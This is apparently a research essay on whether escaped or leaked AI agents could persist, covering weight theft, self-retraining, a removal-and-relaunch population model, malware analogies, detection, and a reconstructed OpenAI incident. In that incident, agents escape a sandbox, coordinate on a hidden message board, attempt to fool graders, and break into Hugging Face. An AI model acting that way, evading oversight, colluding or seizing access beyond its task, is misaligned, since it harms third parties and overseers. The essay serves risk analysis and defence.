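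If the defenders repeatedly removed every running copy and the agent did not return, the self-maintenance claim would be false for that model under those conditions. If they repeatedly failed, the claim would be much more credible, though in a real emergency governments could isolate whole networks, which a company's security team could not do. Either result would apply to only one generation of models. Opus 4.6 succeeded more than 14 times as often as Opus 4 had nine months earlier, so someone would have to repeat the test about as often as developers release models.

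Such a test would need careful containment. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes altered its own code, so they put every barrier outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them.

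## Does an escaped copy fall behind or keep up?

Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code, but it used the same 2025 model for all seven days. That makes little difference over a week, but over two years an agent that could never change its model would face newer defences and far stronger AI systems. Someone with stolen weights would have the same problem, because the weights stay as they were on the day of the theft. But the harm people can do with them may grow or shrink, depending on what everyone else does.

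### What makes an old file less dangerous

Patching has the most direct effect, because a model cannot exploit a flaw on a patched machine. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Someone who later stole Mythos could not use it to exploit those vulnerabilities on patched machines.

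Security fixes can help attackers before they protect users, though. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the underlying flaws and produced working attacks on six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. A model can therefore exploit flaws disclosed long after its training ended, as the worm did using published advisories. An old weights file keeps some of its value as long as people install updates late.

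Stronger models also become common and often cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute, compares prices on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. These are the developers' advertised prices, and a thief would pay only for the hardware. Even so, someone with a stolen copy of a large old model might soon do better to replace it with a new open-weight model.

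An attacker who keeps the old model is still as capable as before, so the leaked file becomes less harmful only if defenders use stronger models.

### How long a leaked model stays ahead

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each major open-weight model and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By this measure, a file that nobody changes falls one day further behind every day, which accounts for the other 29 days.

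For a leak, the 64 days matter more. Someone who stole Fable 5.1's weights on its release day would have had, for about two months, a better model than anyone could download. Raschka's figures for earlier flagship models are 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. His figure for Amazon's Ergo is 175 days, but that is a poor measure of a thief's head start, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Ergo's level four weeks before Ergo came out.

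The lead may last longer in hacking, which matters more for an agent that spreads by breaking in. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview for building attacks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so a thief who had taken Mythos in April would have been ahead for four or five months.

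Hacking ability sometimes spreads faster than general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, put the model about six months behind overall but four months behind in hacking. Developers can also slow the spread of hacking ability. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing it. The best open-weight model overall is therefore not necessarily the one a criminal would want.

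These estimates also depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make open models look closer than they are. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag at 6 to 18 months. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a thief steals a model three months before its release, open models need three months more than the usual lag to catch up with it.

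A leaked frontier model would probably stay ahead of any publicly downloadable model for two months to a year, as long as somebody keeps publishing better ones.

### What makes old weights more capable

People often get more out of a model after its developer has finished the expensive part of training. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed every gain to further training of the same base model, in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This training included practice at finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

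Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis expected the model's release to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3.

A thief could not match the resources of large developers like Z.ai and Moonshot, but even a small budget can improve a model substantially. In early 2025 the s1 project, led by researchers at Stanford, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, already several months old, on only 1,000 worked examples. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15, and then to 17 when the researchers also made it think for longer. Anyone who tested the original model for dangerous abilities on its release day could have missed what it could do after one cheap round of training.

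A better harness can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, another 2025 project, an agent repeatedly rewrote its own harness while the model stayed fixed, and the share of software-repair tasks it solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) describes changes such as better editing tools and having sub-agents review one another's work. Zhou and Freeman saw a similar effect from notes that failed agents left for their successors.

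As hardware gets cheaper, more people can run an old leaked model, although progress in models may matter more than progress in chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of at most a year earlier. This is mainly because developers have learned to fit more ability into fewer weights, which does not shrink a large file that leaked a year ago.

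Most of these improvements also work on newer models. Someone who can fine-tune a stolen model can fine-tune a better public one with the same examples. Later training can therefore make an old model more dangerous without making it competitive again.

### What updating itself would require of an agent

A running agent could try to improve itself without waiting for a person. It could rewrite its harness and notes, fine-tune its weights, train a successor from scratch, or switch to a newer model that somebody else has published. These options differ enormously in the compute they require. The table uses figures from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the s1 project, and DeepSeek's own account of training its V3 model in 2024. For switching, it uses the figure of 3 trillion weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro from *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

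| Update | What changes | Compute in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the harness or notes | Software and text; the weights stay the same | Seconds for a single note; about two weeks and $22,000 in model fees for the Darwin Gödel Machine's long search |
| Fine-tuning | The existing weights, usually by a small amount | s1: 16 H100 processors for 26 minutes, or about 7 processor-hours |
| Training a successor | An entirely new set of weights | DeepSeek-V3: about 2.8 million processor-hours |
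| Switching to a newer public model | The whole file | No training, but at least 19 H100s just to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, even compressed to half a byte per weight |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 400,000 times as much processor time as the s1 fine-tuning. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour, which is not much more than the average ransomware payment that Rohlf cites. But that figure excludes earlier research. DeepSeek also used 2,048 linked processors for about two months, and an outlaw agent would find it hard to rent that many unnoticed. Kimwolf's hijacked devices, with the combined power of roughly 40 H100s, would have needed about eight years to train DeepSeek-V3, which was already outdated in 2026, even if they could have worked together perfectly.

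An agent with modest resources can fine-tune a model, though the s1 team needed sixteen processors to train a model that fits on one. Models can also do some of the work themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), models wrote their own training examples and chose the settings for the update. The system in *SIA* needs a person to supply a task and a verifier, a program that checks its answers, but then changes both its harness and its weights without further human help.

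An escaped agent would have trouble finding a good way to test the skills it needs most. A coding agent can run software tests to see quickly whether a change helped, but an agent trying to get better at hiding may learn that a change was bad only when defenders remove it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) identifies the quality of feedback as a central constraint. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that studies have not yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

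### An agent that replaced its own model

An agent may also change its own weights without being asked. In September 2026 the security lab Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes an experiment that used one open-weight model for two jobs. One instance ran a coding agent, and another ran an application that translated plain English into kelp, a database language the researchers had made up. At first the application got none of the test queries right.

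The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which then powered both the application and any later instance of the agent.

The agent was doing a repair job and changed itself as a side effect. It did not download a newer model, and there was no sign in the experiment that it was trying to survive or become more capable. The researchers had also given it the weights, the training tools and a way to install the result. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had this access, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning unprompted, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

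A loose agent that runs on its own weights would have the same kind of access to them. The experiment suggests that it might retrain itself during an ordinary task, without any special drive to improve itself. It also shows that an agent may have poor control over the outcome. In further tests, a retrained model could reproduce sensitive information from its training data, and retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned.

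### Keeping up by switching models

Switching to newer open-weight models is the easiest way for an agent to keep up, because other people do the research. The agent has to notice a better model, download it, check that it works with its harness and retire the old one. If it always ran the best open-weight model and current lags held, it would stay about three months behind the best closed models in general ability and six to seven months behind in hacking. It would still have far fewer processors than its opponents, but the gap in model quality would stop growing.

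An escaped agent would probably lag further, since few captured machines could run a model with 3 trillion weights. Going by Epoch AI's finding, an agent limited to consumer graphics cards would be up to a year behind. That might be too far behind to threaten a well-defended company, but the agent could probably still compromise neglected servers. If developers stopped publishing better weights, it would be stuck with the last good model it had found, so its future danger depends partly on which weights developers release next.

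Whether the agent would keep its goals after switching models depends on where those goals are stored. In Palisade's four-machine chain, the order to replicate was in the prompt, which a different model could read and follow. The new model might refuse, but in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. If the goal came from the original model's training, it would be lost with the old weights unless the agent described it in its notes or trained it into the new model. The lost refusal in Irregular's experiment suggests that such training could easily change other behaviour too.

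Gorbachev's *Compound Agents Agenda* points out that most of an agent's abilities are in the weights, but that it is far from clear what the agent would treat as its "self". An agent that identified with its weights would have a reason not to switch to a newer model, and would gradually fall behind. One that identified with its notes, or had no view, could switch freely. If many agents were loose, the ones that kept up might be those whose goals are written down in plain text. What survives an escape could then be a harness and a folder of notes, running on a series of models from companies unconnected to the original leak.

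### Evidence that could settle it

The lag figures compare models with other models, so they cannot show whether an old model is becoming less effective against defenders. A better test would follow one set of weights for several years. Researchers could take GLM-5.2, for example, and give a team $10,000 every six months to fine-tune it and improve its harness. The improved model would then attack two closed networks. One would stay as it was in June 2026, while the other would get every new patch and have a professional security team with current tools.

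Results on the unchanged network would show how much ability the team had added. If the model did better there each time but worse on the updated network, defences would be improving faster than the old weights. If it did better on both, nobody should count on a leaked model becoming harmless with age. The researchers should also run the newest open-weight model with the same budget. If the newest model clearly beat the improved old one every time, an agent's ability to switch models would matter more than which weights it had escaped with.

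The models that criminals choose to run would also be useful evidence. When police seize servers that were running AI agents, they could record which models they find and how old those models are. If stolen or outdated weights rarely turn up once better ones are free to download, then criminals, who have the most reason to care, have decided that those weights are not worth running.

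## Can stored weights bring back agents that were removed?

Reseeding, or starting new agents from stored weights after a clean-up, connects the persistence claim to the self-maintenance claim. If the stored file is permanent, agents that could not last by themselves might keep coming back, so defenders could have to keep ending new outbreaks indefinitely.

### A model of removal and relaunch

A simple model shows when this would matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real agent. Let N be the number of running copies, g the growth rate, r the removal rate, and s the number of new agents that people or programs launch each day from stored weights. Then

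dN/dt = (g − r)N + s

The left-hand side is the change in N per day. The term (g − r)N is the net effect of copying and removal, which is proportional to the number of copies already running. Launches add s copies each day, even if none are running. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses an equation of the same form without s to study when a population of misaligned agents would take off.

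Suppose copies double every three days if nobody removes any. This is in line with Anthropic's expectation that a slow replicator would take days to double. Then g is ln 2 ÷ 3, or 0.231 a day, and defenders need an r of 0.231 a day to keep the number of copies constant. Because copying and removal are continuous, this means removing 1 − e^(−0.231), or about 21 per cent, of the copies each day.

If defenders raise r to 0.35, removing about 30 per cent of copies a day, and nobody launches new agents, 10,000 copies fall to one in ln(10,000) ÷ (0.35 − 0.231), or about 77 days. If somebody launches one new agent a week, s is 1/7, and over the long run the population averages s ÷ (r − g), or about 1.2 copies. If launches, copying and removals happen at random at these rates, no copies are running about half the time, but each time the next launch restarts the population. Each launch produces about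 three copies on average, counting the first, before defenders have removed them all.

The table gives the average number of running copies for other values, with the same three-day doubling time:

| Copies removed each day | One launch a week | One launch a day | Ten launches a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (r = 0.25) | 7.5 | 53 | 530 |
| 30% (r = 0.35) | 1.2 | 8.4 | 84 |
| 39% (r = 0.50) | 0.5 | 3.7 | 37 |

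When defenders remove agents only slightly faster than the agents multiply, a small increase in the removal rate greatly reduces the population. Raising the rate from 22 to 30 per cent a day reduces it about as much as preventing five out of every six launches. This is encouraging, because nobody could expect to prevent every launch when many thousands of holders have the weights.

If r is below g, the population can grow without further launches. If r is 0.15, for example, a single new agent has about a 35 per cent chance of taking hold. Otherwise, defenders happen to remove it and its few copies early. Ten separate launches raise the chance that at least one takes hold to about 99 per cent. A population that takes hold passes 10,000 copies in three or four months, and later launches add little to it.

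So stored weights can keep a declining population from disappearing or supply the first copy of a growing one, but g and r determine whether the population declines or grows. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows more generally that steady new arrivals keep a population above zero even if each arrival's descendants would die out.

The numbers in the table also stay low only if defenders keep working when there are almost no copies left to remove. If they stopped after shutting down the last copy, r would fall to zero, and the next launch would grow to about 1,000 copies within a month. Defenders could eventually stop if there were no stored weights to launch from.

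### What the model leaves out

The equation treats the number of copies as continuous, so even a hundredth of a copy can grow back into a population. A real population ends when defenders remove its last copy, and small populations often die out by chance. Because the plain equation leaves out these effects, it overstates the danger of small outbreaks.

Hiding, by contrast, would help agents last longer than the model predicts. The model gives every copy the same chance of removal. If 100 of the 10,000 copies instead lay dormant, made no new copies, and disappeared at only 1 per cent a day, about 46 of them would remain after 77 days, when the model has one copy left. If those copies then became active, they would restart the outbreak without anyone using stored weights. Agents would also raise g if they found new ways in, and defenders would raise r if they learned from each copy they caught.

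The supply of machines also limits growth. If there are 100,000 suitable machines and growth slows in proportion to the share already taken, a population with g at 0.231 and r at 0.15 levels off at about 35,000 copies. The same limit makes removal less effective than it looks, because a machine that defenders clean but don't repair can be infected again.

Crawley and Tanaka consider the case where agents work together on break-ins. A larger group may then succeed more often, so g rises with N. In one of their examples, with invented numbers, a population of 16 agents shrinks but one of more than about 463 grows, although no individual agent is any more capable. Under those conditions, agents launched from stored weights one at a time would die out, but launching 500 at once could start a lasting outbreak. The model assumes that machines never run short and that larger groups are no easier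 to detect, both of which favour the agents.

Märtens, Asghari and colleagues warn in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* (2016) that standard epidemic models often fail to capture how sophisticated worms behave. The model here is simpler than those models. It helps separate the effects of s, g and r, but it cannot predict any of them.

### Agents that download the weights themselves

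Reseeding does not always need a person. An agent may fetch public weights itself, as some did in tests by Air and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often, fetching a Qwen model that Claude's developer, Anthropic, could not have deleted.

An agent that can do this doesn't need to store any weights. Its harness and prompt could stay on a machine too weak to run the AI model, then download the weights after gaining access to a better machine. Until then, the harness would have to rely on an ordinary script because it would have no AI model to call. Defenders who had shut down every running AI model would still have to find these small programs. The programs would count towards s in the model, although no human would be launching the agents.

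If nobody has published the stolen weights, each copy of the agent would have to carry them or get them from another copy, so wiping the infected machines would also destroy most of the stored files. The thief's own copy and any backups would remain. This is a reason to respond quickly to a theft, before somebody posts the weights where agents can find them.

### Malware that came back from stored code

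Malware has a long history of leaked code and runaway programs, and in several cases we can tell which of the two kept the problem going.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, code for breaking into Windows computers that most experts traced to the US National Security Agency. Like a file of weights, it did nothing until somebody built a working system around it. Within a month, attackers had used it to build a worm, WannaCry, which started spreading on 12 May and encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Most of the spread stopped when a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before attacking. But the leaked code was still available, and in June different attackers used it in another worm, NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage, according to Guan and colleagues.

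Here the stored code caused the second outbreak, and stopping the running copies of WannaCry could not have prevented it. Installing the patch that Microsoft had published in March, before the leak, could have prevented it, because EternalBlue could not get into a patched computer.

Mirai is a longer test. It infects routers, cameras and video recorders by trying factory-set passwords, and joins them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an operator uses to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traces it from its first appearance on 1 August 2016. It infected about 64,500 devices in 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. On 30 September one of its creators published the source code, which meant other people could build their own large botnets, as Hackett (2016) wrote in *Why a Hacker Dumped Code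 Behind Colossal Website-Trampling Botnet*.

By February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 groups of Mirai control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. The original botnet was the largest until early October 2016, but two newer ones had overtaken it by the middle of that month. Infections across all the Mirai botnets peaked at 600,000 in late November, after someone added a way to infect another kind of router, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February.

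Restarting an infected device removed the malware. Infected devices could search for new victims, but a separate program run by the operators had to install Mirai on each new device. Mirai was therefore closer to a hosted agent than to a self-maintaining one. The published code outlasted the infections, and there were still people willing to use it. The three creators later pleaded guilty and helped the FBI, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, but by then the code was publicly available. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* counts 116 branches among more than 21,000 samples.

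Two descendants, Aisuru and Kimwolf, were still active when the US Justice Department announced the seizure of their control servers on 19 March 2026. Only 9 per cent of Aisuru's reported server addresses survived the operation, but within four months there were more than twice as many as before it. Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets. The network company Nokia, which took part in the operation, reported that the number of devices joining attacks each day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million.

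These figures are rough. Anyone can submit addresses to the public database behind the Aisuru count, so the count may partly reflect closer attention after the takedown. The causes are also hard to separate, since some servers and presumably some operators survived. Censys attributes the persistence mainly to a steady supply of insecure devices, and notes that some other botnets use Mirai's method without its code. The leak saved later operators a lot of work, but some might have managed without it.

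Emotet is a clearer example of reseeding. Criminals spread this malware mostly by email, infected more than a million computers, and sold other gangs access to them. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its control servers, then used them to send an update that deleted Emotet from infected machines on 25 April. In mid-November its operators began installing a modified version through computers that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected.

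For more than six months, Emotet had almost no working population. It came back because people still had the source code and somewhere to launch it from. In the model's terms, the police had brought N close to zero but had not eliminated s. Arresting everyone with the code might have prevented the return. That was at least imaginable because Emotet's owners had kept the program to themselves, but it would be impossible to arrest everyone with a copy of a popular open-weight model.

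### Malware that outlived its operators

Conficker lasted for the opposite reason. This Windows worm appeared in November 2008. Trend Micro says estimates of its peak go as high as 9 million infected machines. Early in 2009, companies and researchers began taking over the web addresses its operators used to control it. The operators managed a few updates that spring, but they lost control of the botnet and eventually abandoned it.

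The worm kept spreading. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable computers. They then fell by a median of 37 per cent a year, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover. At that rate, 10,000 infections would take almost 20 years to fall to one, compared with 77 days in the illustration above.

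The running copies declined this slowly because owners of infected machines had not installed a patch or did not know about the infection, not because anyone had kept a stored copy of the code. National centres for helping people clean their computers made no visible difference. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because nobody controlled it anymore. Defenders might have removed it much faster if it had still been doing serious harm.

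Mozi, a botnet that first appeared in 2019, comes closer to maintaining itself indefinitely. Like Mirai, it infects household devices, but each infected device also stores the malware and passes it on, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Mozi was still spreading two years later. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, not far below earlier estimates of about 17,000 in 2022.

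The individual infections were mostly short. Half lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the average was about two days. To keep 12,500 devices infected at that average, Mozi would need roughly 6,000 new infections a day. The researchers found no new versions or instructions, and the newest flaw it used dated from 2022, so nobody seems to have been maintaining it. (Somebody could have relaunched an old version without leaving any sign, but nothing in the data requires this.)

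Mozi's stable size makes more sense if the supply of vulnerable devices limits it. If its growth and removal rates were fixed, any small difference between them would make the population grow or shrink, so it would be unlikely to stay level for long. As some devices recover, others become available, and a device whose owner has only restarted it can be infected again. In one Pakistani network, the number of infected addresses jumped from 4 to 1,014 in the autumn of 2025, perhaps because the provider had connected a batch of old equipment. Removing copies would do little good if vulnerable devices kept arriving.

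The table shows what kept each of the five going:

| Malware | Stored code | Running copies | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue worms, 2017 | Made a second worm possible | Mattered little after each outbreak | Built and launched each worm |
| Mirai and its descendants, 2016 to 2026 | Let new operators start their own botnets | Searched for victims but needed the operators' servers | Essential, though replaceable |
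| Emotet, 2021 | Survived the takedown | Almost all deleted | Relaunched it |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Not needed | Declined over many years | Not needed after 2009 |
| Mozi, from 2019 | Not needed, as far as anyone can tell | Replaced one another | Not needed after 2023 |

Every case that depended on stored code also depended on people. The two that lasted without people did so because copies were still running. This fits the distinction between the persistence claim and the self-maintenance claim. Malware therefore offers no good example of a stored file bringing back a removed population without human help, as an agent that downloads its own weights might.

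### Where the comparison with malware fails

Agents are in some ways easier to remove than malware. Mozi can run on a cheap router, but an agent that carries its own weights needs a scarcer, more powerful machine, whose owner is more likely to notice it. With fewer machines to run on, the agent population is smaller, and a single new batch of insecure equipment is less likely to replenish it. These differences will shrink if small models keep improving.

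Other differences favour the agents. A patch that would have stopped Conficker might not keep out the worm built by Guan and colleagues, whose copies also share the passwords they find. The copies might therefore get back into a cleaned machine if its owner has not changed the password.

EternalBlue also became less useful as people installed Microsoft's patch, but old weights can be used to exploit newer flaws too. Launching an agent may also require less skill. Mirai's new operators had to set up control servers and adapt the code, while a capable agent could do much of that work once a person started it.

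People who launch self-maintaining agents may also have weaker motives than botnet operators. Mirai's operators could rent out their botnets, and Emotet's could sell access to infected computers. An agent that keeps its earnings to pay for its own compute gives its launcher no income, which might reduce s by leaving only a few vandals and enthusiasts willing to launch one. An agent that shares its earnings would attract more people, but the police could trace the payments.

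A few thousand forgotten agents could also be much more harmful than the same number of abandoned worms. Conficker's remaining copies did little after their operators left because they were waiting for instructions. Mozi's copies still spread, but nobody is using them to attack anyone. An agent with a goal in its prompt would not need further instructions from an operator.

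## Can anyone tell whether a copy is still out there?

Researchers could count Conficker's abandoned infections for years because infected machines kept contacting web addresses that defenders had taken over, but they had no similar way to count copies of the worm's code stored on people's drives. Defenders would have the same trouble with AI, and they can't remove copies they haven't found.

### What files and running agents give away

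A weights file is easiest to notice while somebody is copying it. Security experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network is conspicuous. Transferring a model with 3 trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes at one gigabit per second. A company can set an alarm for transfers this large, especially on the servers that hold its weights, which rarely need to send out so much data.

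Transfers of small models are much harder to notice. Qwen3.6-27B would take about seven minutes to transfer at the same speed, and a compressed model with nine billion weights, about the size of a film, would take 36 seconds. Many people download such models for ordinary reasons, so a defender who saw the transfer would learn little from it. Watching for large transfers helps to protect the leading companies' private models, but does little against the small replicators that Zhou and Freeman expect. Once the transfer is over, a stored file of any size produces no further signs.

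A running agent keeps producing signs, though different people see them:

| Sign | Who can see it | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and processor use | The machine's owner or hosting company | That a demanding program is running | Whether somebody authorised it |
| Network traffic | Network operators and the sites the agent contacts | Which machines are involved and how much data moves | Which model is behind it |
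| Accounts and credentials | Cloud companies and websites | What an account did, and when | Whether its owner, a thief or an agent was using it |
| Payments | Banks and payment companies | Who is paying for the servers | Anything about an agent that steals its compute |
| Requests to a hosted model | The model's provider | What the agent reads and writes | Anything about an agent running on its own weights |

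These signs make waiting informative. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an agent is loose, and that on any day somebody has a 2 per cent chance of noticing it if it is. After 90 days without a sighting, the chance that it is out there falls to just under 2 per cent. If the worry is instead that somebody stole a file and stored it, 90 quiet days change nothing, and the chance is still one in ten. (Both starting figures are invented, and a dormant agent would be much harder to notice than an active one.)

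### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented escape so far began with a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a short text, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI that could reach the internet.

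Agents in training runs had been misusing the Artifactory server since May, when they began leaving messages for one another on it and using it to get online. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not understand its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

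On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI explains in its technical report that responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents were back on the internet, and by that evening they had a new message board. OpenAI was still running the research model behind most of them, which had been trained while the earlier board existed and had practised this behaviour.

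Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

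Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out the flags by other means but believed that a grader would check their method, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face for fooling the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents' attack on another company served no purpose.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 data-processing workers, take full control of at least one machine and download four private code repositories. On captured servers, they installed a small script that fetched new commands every five seconds. The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to the company's own timeline, quoted by forum user skybrian in *A technical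 timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged it. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. But most of the attack had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents ended at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them but do not know what it was. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well Hugging Face could have removed agents that kept running.

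Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed more than 17,000 recorded events to an automated agent system. The company did not know which model the system used, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI discovered that its own models were the attackers.

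### A hosted agent in practice

On the published evidence, this incident belongs in the hosted-agent row of the four-case table. The models ran on OpenAI's servers throughout, and the harness apparently did too. The agents left scripts, files and credentials on other companies' machines, but once OpenAI stopped the runs, the only work left was to clean these up.

OpenAI could have switched off the agents at any time, but they had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert that led it to act. The ability to switch off a hosted agent is little use until the provider knows there is one to switch off. Hugging Face could see the attack but not the model, while OpenAI had the model's transcripts but was not watching them closely enough. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

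In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the day before, on 19 July, a different internal model in a separate test found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to make a new administrator credential. OpenAI notes that these agents did not need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create new credentials at any time.

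Agents also deliberately handed work to one another. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent called PHASEONE10841 that was working on an impossible task when a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived on the board. The older agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newer one went on to direct hundreds of others. The weights hadn't moved, but the project could continue after the first agent's run ended. Someone looking for surviving copies of an agent could easily miss that another agent was continuing its work.

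### Whether the weights could have left

After OpenAI's disclosure, some writers on AI risk demanded that the company show that no copy of its model was running elsewhere. They accepted that such a copy was unlikely, but argued that a company that had overlooked an escape for days could not expect others to take its word. They wanted the same demonstration after every escape.

Others replied that nobody had given any reason to suspect a theft, and that the usual layout of these systems makes one difficult. An AI company normally runs the model, the harness and the agent's commands on separate computers, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox controls only the machine that runs its commands, which has no copy of the weights. To steal them, it would have to reach the inference server or the company's model storage, and then get a very large file past limits on outgoing data.

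This is a good reply to the idea that leaving the sandbox is nearly the same as stealing the weights, but it is less reassuring about what happened later. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 entries from a service that stores passwords and keys. OpenAI describes the cluster as one that supported the agents' virtual machines, which suggests that it was separate from the model servers. The technical report does not explain whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to weights. It describes no theft of weights, but does not explicitly conclude that none took place.

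Wijk and colleagues cannot tell whether a copy is still out there either. Their investigation covered events up to 13 July and excluded the extent of the security breach, so they did not examine the agents' most successful attack on OpenAI itself.

The weights probably stayed where they were. The agents were trying to fool a grader, and copying their own model elsewhere would not have helped. The largest single file whose size OpenAI's timeline gives was 731 megabytes, about 1/74 the size of Qwen3.6-27B, and the agents were bringing it in rather than sending it out. But the demand was for evidence from OpenAI, and an outsider's guess about the agents' aims is a poor substitute for that evidence.

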